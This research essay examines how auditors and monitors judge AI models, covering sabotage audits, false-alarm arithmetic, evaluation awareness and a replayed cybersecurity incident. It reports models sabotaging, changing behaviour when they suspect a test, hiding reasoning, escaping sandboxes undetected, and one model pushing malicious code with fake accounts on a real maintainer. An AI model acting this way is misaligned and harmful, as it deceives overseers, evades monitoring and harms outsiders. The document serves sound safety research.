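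The benign models aroused some suspicion. While monitoring other AI systems, one of them gave a clearly false report. The researcher looked for more clear sabotage, found none, and did not accuse the model. In a separate evaluation, one of the two benign models graded individual replies from all five models for subtle signs of sabotage, and it flagged some of the benign models' replies too. When it looked only for blatant sabotage, it flagged none of the benign models' replies.

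The automated audit did worse without the researcher. Its summary report and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. The scores and summaries of individual transcripts almost always recorded the sabotage correctly, but the overall report lost this evidence among thousands of other transcripts, many of which showed milder misconduct. Average scores are also a poor way to detect a disposition that shows in only a few conversations out of thousands. The researcher found the sabotage by reading the transcripts with the worst scores.

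The saboteurs did not try to hide, and one wrote in its reasoning that its "actual hidden goal is to sabotage Anthropic". This audit therefore gives little evidence of how well the same method would work on a model that conceals its aims.

### The auditor affects the score

Two auditors can form very different impressions of the same target because they create different situations. In *Audit tools of the trade*, Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026) tested how much this depends on the material the auditor has. Their auditors used Petri to find out whether a target would take improper shortcuts in coding tasks that it could not complete honestly. Some auditors had no extra material, and others had a real codebase to draw on for their scenarios. A third group had transcripts of the target from a published test of the same behaviour, along with the abstract of the paper on that test. The table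 gives the three judges' average scores, from 1 to 10, where 10 is the worst.

| Auditor | Target | No extra material | Codebase | Transcripts and abstract |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 1.7 | 1.4 | 4.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Grok 4.5 | 1.7 | 1.6 | 6.1 |
| Grok 4.5 | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 3.9 | 1.8 | 7.0 |
| Grok 4.5 | Grok 4.5 | 4.8 | 1.3 | 9.1 |

Grok 4.5 looks almost faultless in one of these audits and close to the worst possible in another, although the target was the same model throughout. The scores rise in the last column mainly because the auditors learned what sort of task leads a model to cheat, rather than learning the target's own weaknesses from its transcripts. Scores rose nearly as much when Slater and colleagues supplied the abstract without the transcripts. With a different description of the same misconduct, the transcripts and abstract did not change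 the scores. Neither had a consistent effect on scores for flattery or for compliance with harmful instructions.

The targets were ordinary models with no planted trait, so nobody knows which of the scores is closest to the truth.

Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) warns that Petri's scores are useful mainly for comparing models, because the absolute values depend on a largely arbitrary choice of scenarios. Comparisons can also mislead. When Anthropic made the scenarios more realistic, several models took fewer drastic steps on their own initiative. Anthropic thinks this was probably because the opportunities had become less obvious and some models missed them. Those models would have looked better behaved even if they were just as likely to act on the opportunities they noticed.

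### From planted traits to ordinary ones

Most of this evidence probably overstates how well observers would judge an ordinary assistant. Planted traits often differ more from one target to another than ordinary ones do. Statisticians can estimate the effect of a narrower range with this formula:

r′ = u·r / √(1 − r² + u²·r²)

Here *r* is the correlation among the planted targets, *u* is the trait's spread among ordinary assistants divided by its spread among the planted targets, and *r′* is the expected correlation among the ordinary assistants. The formula assumes that raters' errors are the same size in both groups.

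| Correlation among planted targets | Ordinary assistants vary half as much | Ordinary assistants vary a quarter as much |
|---|---|---|
| .55 | .31 | .16 |
| .75 | .49 | .27 |
| .85 | .63 | .37 |

Nobody has measured *u* for the traits in these studies, so the table only illustrates how quickly accuracy can fall. A rater that reaches .85 when some targets are "timid, silent, unsociable" and others are the opposite may be only moderately good at ranking five commercial assistants that are all fairly talkative.

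Raters also have an advantage when they rate targets in the same terms the researchers used to describe them. Huang and Hadfi described their targets with adjectives from the Big Five theory of personality, and their observers filled in a questionnaire based on the same theory. A model wrote the conversation scenarios to reveal those five traits. Wigler and colleagues used the same 60 questions for both the descriptions and the ratings. An ordinary assistant's dispositions come from training and may not match any trait with a common name. For example, a model might defer to users about their own jobs but not about their health, and a questionnaire on agreeableness would miss the distinction.

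A planted trait is usually a single oddity in an otherwise familiar model, and the auditor knows there is something to find. An ordinary assistant may instead have many mild tendencies that partly hide one another, as milder misconduct hid two of the saboteurs from the automated audit.

Finally, an auditor can sometimes find traces of the training used to plant a disposition instead of the disposition itself. In AuditBench, asking targets to continue raw text worked best on those that had learned from documents, with success rates of 83 to 87 per cent, probably because the targets reproduced something like those documents. A disposition that arose as a side effect of ordinary training would have no documents describing it.

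Some differences make planted dispositions harder to detect than natural ones. The AuditBench targets were trained not to confess, which is unusual for an ordinary assistant with a bad habit. Planting can also damage a model's ability to converse and explain itself. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) examined 80 published models with hidden rules for decisions such as whether to buy a car. These models had learned to answer only "yes" or "no", and one shown as an example gave no reasons when asked to explain a decision. Their scores for general conversation had fallen to 86 per cent of the original model's. The researchers planted the same rules by a gentler method, which largely repaired the damage.

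In a second set of 19 models, Wang and colleagues found that a tool for translating internal activity into words revealed the planted quirk more often in models that had kept more of their general knowledge (a rank correlation of .76). A tool that fails on a model damaged in this way might therefore work on an undamaged one. But training on documents left traces in some models' internal activity that made the quirk easier to detect. Audit results thus depend partly on how the traits were planted, and a developer should want to see them hold up under several planting methods before relying on them.

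### Why most alarms can be false

Even an accurate test can produce mostly false alarms if the trait is rare. Suppose a regulator screens 1,000 assistants for a secret loyalty to one supplier, and 5 per cent of them have it. The test detects 80 per cent of the assistants that have the trait and wrongly flags 20 per cent of those that don't. It therefore flags 40 assistants correctly and 190 wrongly.

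| | Flagged | Cleared | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has the trait | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Does not have it | 190 | 760 | 950 |
| Total | 230 | 770 | 1,000 |

Only 40 of the 230 alarms are right, or about 17 per cent. In general, where *h* is the rate of hits, *f* the rate of false alarms and *p* the prevalence of the trait:

share of alarms that are right = h·p / (h·p + f·(1 − p))

A regulator who banned every assistant the test flagged would be wrong about five times out of six. The test is still useful, because a flagged assistant is more than three times as likely to have the trait as one chosen at random, and a cleared one has only a 1.3 per cent chance of having it.

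An audit exercise can hide this problem because the planted trait is common in it. If three in five models are saboteurs, as in Treutlein and colleagues' audit, 86 per cent of the same test's alarms would be correct. The auditor would seem highly reliable in the exercise, but most of its alarms among ordinary models would be false.

Reducing false alarms helps far more than catching the last few cases. If the test detected every assistant with the trait, the share of alarms that are correct would rise only from 17 to 21 per cent. If it instead wrongly flagged only 2 per cent of assistants without the trait, down from 20, the share would rise to 68 per cent. The regulator could also give the 230 flagged assistants a second, equally accurate test. If its errors were independent of the first test's, it would flag 32 assistants with the trait and 38 without, so 46 per cent of the remaining alarms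 would be correct. If both tests used model raters that misjudge loyalty in the same way, the second would mostly repeat the first one's false alarms.

Researchers therefore need to audit many more benign models. To show with 95 per cent confidence that an auditor's false-alarm rate is below 5 per cent, they would need to audit 59 benign models without a false alarm.

False alarms also add up in an audit of one model. If a judge wrongly flags 1 per cent of harmless transcripts, a benign model with 2,100 transcripts will have about 21 flagged ones, and an auditor who treats any flagged transcript as proof will condemn every model she examines. She can guard against this by running the same scenarios on models she has good reason to think are benign, and reading the worst transcripts from all the models without knowing which model produced each one.

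## Judging a system that may know it is watched

An auditor who reads test transcripts usually wants to know how a model will behave when nobody is testing it. People who know that someone is judging them often try to influence the judgment, which psychologists call impression management. Findings on how this affects observers' accuracy seem to conflict.

### Job interviews, lies and best behaviour

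Job applicants have a reason to try to make a good impression. Levashina and Campion (2007), in *Measuring Faking in the Employment Interview*, found that more than 90 per cent of undergraduate applicants faked in interviews. That figure includes mild exaggeration, and estimates for behaviour closer to lying ranged from 28 to 75 per cent.

Interviewers would probably miss many of these lies. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined studies in which more than 24,000 people judged whether others were lying, without special equipment or training. The judges were right about 54 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. They correctly identified 61 per cent of true statements but 47 per cent of lies. If half of an applicant's statements are lies and the interviewer is as accurate as these judges, about 55 per cent of the statements the interviewer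 thinks are lies will be lies.

*Your Best Self Helps Reveal Your True Self* (Human, Biesanz and colleagues, 2012) reports a more encouraging result. The researchers asked randomly chosen participants to put their best face forward and pressed the others less to make a good impression. Observers liked the first group more but also judged them more accurately. Observers' ratings of this group agreed better with the participants' descriptions of their own distinctive traits and with their intelligence test scores.

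The two results are compatible because the observers had different tasks. In the studies of lying, observers had to decide whether one statement was true, and the liars were trying to hide the answer. In the other experiment, observers judged many traits that people had little reason to hide. People who were trying to impress were also more engaging, which probably helped observers notice what was distinctive about them. An interviewer can therefore judge correctly that an eager applicant is sociable and quick-witted, and still believe his false claim to have managed 20 people.

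If all applicants exaggerate their diligence equally, the interviewer can still rank them correctly, but if only the lazy ones do, her ranking will suffer too.

The encouraging result probably applies less to safety tests of AI models. People trying to make a good impression can do so in different ways, one by telling jokes and another by listening well. But a test of whether a model respects limits usually has one approved way to behave, so models that recognize the test may all act alike. The model may also have reason to hide the trait an auditor is looking for.

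### How test transcripts could mislead

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition or suspicion that it is being tested. Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues (2026), in *Loss of Oversight*, a UK AISI report based partly on interviews with 25 experts, use the term "evaluation gaming" for a model that recognizes a test and changes its behaviour accordingly. They consider this a growing threat to audits. The argument for distrusting test transcripts has three premises:

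1. The transcripts that observers read come largely from tests.
2. Models can recognize tests.
3. Models behave differently when they recognize a test.

If all three are true, the transcripts give a wrong impression of how the models behave elsewhere. The size of the error depends on how often a model suspects a test and how much that suspicion changes its behaviour:

misconduct in use − misconduct in tests = (s_T − s_U) × (b − a)

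Here *s_T* is the share of tests in which the model suspects it is being tested, and *s_U* is the share of ordinary sessions in which it does. The model misbehaves at rate *a* when it suspects a test and at rate *b* when it does not. The formula assumes that tests and ordinary sessions offer the same opportunities for misconduct. The table gives four invented cases.

| | Suspects a test: in tests / in use | Misconduct: if it suspects / if not | Misconduct in tests | Misconduct in use |
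|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspects mainly tests and behaves better in them | 90% / 10% | 1% / 10% | 1.9% | 9.1% |
| Suspects a test almost everywhere | 90% / 90% | 1% / 10% | 1.9% | 1.9% |
| Behaves the same either way | 90% / 10% | 10% / 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Behaves worse because it thinks nothing is real | 90% / 10% | 10% / 1% | 9.1% | 1.9% |

In every row, the model suspects a test in 90 per cent of tests, yet the tests underestimate misconduct in one row, overestimate it in another and are accurate in the other two. A high rate of evaluation awareness is therefore a reason to doubt a test result, but an observer needs the other three numbers to correct it.

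### Whether transcripts come mainly from tests

Outside observers rely heavily on tests, because tests create temptations that seldom occur in ordinary use and because companies rarely publish their users' conversations. Developers depend less on tests because they also have records of real use. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI found signs in 0.76 per cent of the traffic from use inside the company that a model thought it was in a simulation.

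Some test transcripts also record real misconduct. For example, the four break-ins that Anthropic found show that a model can mistake real surroundings for a test.

### Suspecting a test, saying so and acting on it

A model can suspect it is being tested without saying so, and even when it says so, its behavior may not change. Researchers measure suspicion, mentions of it, and changes in behavior in different ways, so their percentages are not directly comparable.

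The highest recent figure comes from UK AISI, which published *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) in December. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) that in one of AISI's tests, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 per cent of cases. An alignment evaluation tests whether a model acts as its developers intend, rather than how capable it is. However, the model may have considered this possibility without believing it. A careful agent might raise the question every time, decide that it makes no difference and carry on. The figure also doesn't measure how often the model has the same thought in ordinary work.

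A model can identify the purpose of a test far more often when asked than in its written reasoning. When Järviniemi and colleagues tested the earlier Claude Mythos 5 on cybersecurity tasks, its reasoning mentioned that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 2 per cent of runs. When they asked it afterwards what the evaluation was for, 45 per cent of its answers identified a test of alignment. The model may have suspected this without writing it down, or the question may have prompted it to think about the purpose for the first time.

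If a model's transcript does not mention being tested, that is also becoming weaker evidence that the model did not suspect a test. UK AISI found that recent models are better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when prompted to, although they struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. The institute did not measure how often models do this in ordinary use. It also found that GPT-6 Astra could solve mathematics problems without writing any steps, including some that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes. A model that can do this much unwritten reasoning can probably also suspect a test without writing it down.

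In Anthropic's own assessment of Mythos 5.2, an investigator uses tools that interpret the model's internal activity during an audit conversation, and a judge scores the evidence from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more for evaluation awareness means the evidence connects the model's recognition that it is being tested to a specific choice. Mythos 5.2 reached that level in 43 per cent of transcripts, compared with 36 per cent for Opus 5.5, 35 per cent for Mythos 5.1 and 32 per cent for Opus 5.

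These figures come from the model's system card, the safety document that Anthropic publishes with a new model. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, acknowledges that Anthropic has made a serious effort to measure awareness, but objects that the card contains almost no estimate of the direction or size of its effect on behaviour. The objection is a good one, since a model that refuses a dangerous request because it suspects a test and a model that only mentions its suspicion to the user could both receive a 6. Anthropic had also acknowledged in its August risk report that evaluation awareness might be more common than it believed.

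Other evidence suggests that being watched can change what models do. OpenAI found that agents wrote noticeably less reasoning when told that a monitor was watching. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) cites an experiment in which models trained on descriptions of evaluation procedures refused harmful requests more often on safety benchmarks. Such training could help a model recognize a test, but it might also make the model more cautious in general. Researchers could separate the two effects by checking whether the model also refuses more requests that do not look like a test.

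### The replay of the July incident

UK AISI's October report illustrates how hard it is to interpret improvement. It concerns the cybersecurity test of July 2026, in which seven models made 122 attempts. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the institute found 19 unsanctioned actions on the real internet, 17 of them by Mythos 5. In the worst case, the model submitted malicious code to a software project and used fake accounts to press the maintainer, a real person with no connection to the test, to accept it. According to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026), no real-world harm resulted.

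Järviniemi and colleagues replayed the incident in a simulation. They gave models a summary of the work up to the point where Mythos 5 was about to submit the code, then let them continue. Some versions of the summary included up to 16 pieces of information suggesting that the maintainer was a real person outside the test.

When the researchers separately asked Mythos 5 about an attack, about four additions to the summary were enough for it to usually say that the attack would be out of scope and would harm a real person. With all 16 additions, it still continued the attack in all 25 runs. When the summary also included an explicit instruction not to attack, it continued in 3 of 25. Asking the model would therefore have given an observer a much more favorable impression of it than watching it work.

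The researchers then gave eight models 100 varied cybersecurity challenges in simulated environments and recorded how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. They also looked at the models' written reasons for stopping short of an attack.

| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for not doing so |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
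| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 both have perfect scores, but GPT-5.5 mostly wrote that an attack would be difficult, so it might attack if doing so were easier. The figures for Opus 4.8 may be too low, because most of its runs ended early when it ran out of space for text.

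Anthropic's newer models attacked far less than Mythos 5, but they also suspected much more often that they were in an alignment evaluation. They may have attacked less because Anthropic trained them better to respect limits, because they recognized the test, or both. XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic thinks better training may have contributed, while UK AISI says it cannot rule out an effect of evaluation awareness.

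Suspicion and good behaviour could also be correlated because they share a cause. A model that stops to consider whether its target is a real person is more likely to wonder whether the whole situation is a test. Its caution would then produce both the suspicion and the refusal, and it might behave just as well without the suspicion.

Comparing runs of the same model with and without written suspicion would not show whether suspicion changes its behaviour. Mythos 5.1's attack rate of 0.3 per cent comes from a single attack in 300 runs, which is too few for any comparison. Even with more attacks, the runs in which a model became suspicious might differ in other ways, such as having clumsier scenarios.

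In another test, UK AISI gave models sabotage attempts that were already under way. Claude Mythos Preview actively continued them 7 per cent of the time and Opus 4.7 never did. The institute also advises caution about these results, partly because evaluation awareness is increasing.

### When a model thinks nothing is real

A model can also behave worse when it suspects a test. If it thinks its targets are imaginary, it may see no harm in attacking them. But if it thinks a safety team is checking its conduct, it has a reason to behave well. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore measure awareness of an alignment evaluation separately from awareness of a simulation.

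In 89 per cent of runs, GPT-6 Astra stated that its tool results were fabricated, compared with 24 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and less than 10 per cent for the other models. This was true, so its attack rate of 32 per cent may be higher than it would be with real targets. Its attacks still exceeded the limits it had been given.

A model's statement that it is in a simulation is not always reliable evidence of why it acts as it does. When Järviniemi and colleagues asked Mythos 5 whether the maintainer was real, it often gave bad reasons for thinking the maintainer was not. In 90 per cent of its answers, it took a file written for an AI coding assistant as evidence of a staged target, although many human programmers keep such files. The researchers identified 15 kinds of invalid reason, all supporting the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated.

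Mythos 5 also became more likely to say the maintainer was simulated as its attack went on. Another model reviewed what Mythos 5 had learned from its tools in 25 of these runs. It found that the evidence pointed away from any link between the maintainer and the test in 18 runs, and towards a link in only one. Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning", because the model's conclusions seemed to depend on what would let it finish its task. They suspect that training rewarded such reasoning, but knew too little about the training to check.

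They therefore recommend treating misconduct as important evidence even when the model says that nothing is real. Arithmetic supports this advice. Suppose a developer has 10,000 test transcripts and a million from real use, and the model mentions a simulation in 20 per cent of the tests and 0.76 per cent of the real sessions. That gives 2,000 tests and 7,600 real sessions, so about 79 per cent of such transcripts come from real use.

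### Making tests more realistic

One reply to the argument is to build tests that models do not recognize. If a model misbehaves in a realistic scenario without suspecting a test, an observer has strong evidence about how it might act in a similar real situation. Good behaviour is harder to interpret, because the model may have suspected a test without writing so, or may have missed the opportunity to misbehave.

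Realism is also becoming harder to achieve. Järviniemi and colleagues left GPT-6 Astra out of their main analysis of the replay because it so often recognized the simulation. Testing on real systems can avoid that problem, but then the model's mistakes may harm real people. The July test was realistic partly because the models had internet access, which UK AISI no longer provides as standard in its cybersecurity tests.

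Experts disagree about how much staged temptations can show, according to *Loss of Oversight*. The answer probably depends on the decision the test is meant to inform. A company choosing between two models needs both to be about equally likely to suspect a test, or it may choose the one that is better at spotting tests. A company that wants to find and fix faults can use any misconduct that a test reveals.

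### Looking at real use

Observers who have records from real use don't need to generalize from tests, since the records show the behaviour they want to know about. The records can also show how often a model suspects a test during ordinary work, which is *s_U* in the formula. But serious misconduct may be too rare to appear in a sample, and observers have to recognize it when it does.

Companies usually need AI monitors to search so many records, but they can miss misconduct. Anthropic's monitor would probably not have flagged Mythos 5's behaviour in one of the company's incidents, because the model's mistaken reasoning made its actions seem legitimate.

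Monitors that read only a model's actions may do worse with newer models. In one experiment, the UK AISI asked models to try to escape a simulated sandbox, an environment that restricts what a model can do. The pre-release Mythos 5.2 was tested without its usual safeguards. In the version with the weakest protection, it escaped without triggering an alarm in 45 per cent of the attempts it made, compared with less than 15 per cent for earlier models. It refused to try in 64 per cent of runs, so it escaped undetected in about 16 per cent of all runs.

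In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report behind UK AISI's December findings, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) write that some properties that make monitoring possible are weakening faster than they expected. The institute still considers monitoring useful, especially for misconduct that is hard to hide or requires long reasoning. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions.

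### Varying the suspicion

To find out whether suspicion changes a model's behaviour, researchers have to vary the suspicion and keep everything else the same. They could give a model the same task many times and add evidence that it is being tested to a random half of the runs. If there are enough runs, and the model misbehaves in 2 per cent of those with the evidence and 4 per cent of those without it, the evidence probably caused the difference. Comparing an older model with a newer one would mix the effect of suspicion with the effect of better training.

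In the replay of the July incident, added information made Mythos 5 more likely to say that the maintainer was real, but the model kept attacking. This is evidence that believing it was in a simulation was not the only cause of the attacks. The replay does not explain why newer models attacked less, because the researchers did not separately vary whether the models suspected an alignment evaluation.

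Researchers also have to check that the added evidence works, because telling a model "this is not a test" could make it more suspicious. They could instead try to reduce suspicion by changing the model's internal activity, but this might also change its caution or its ability to do the task. In either case, they should measure suspicion in both groups and check whether unrelated behaviour has changed.

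These experiments need many runs when misconduct is rare. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference between rates of 2 and 4 per cent, researchers would need about 1,100 independent runs in each group. Detecting a difference between 0.2 and 0.4 per cent would take about ten times as many. If researchers cannot afford that many runs of a long agent task, they could start with a more common fault, such as the agent reporting a check it did not make. However, an effect of suspicion on that fault might not carry over to more serious misconduct.
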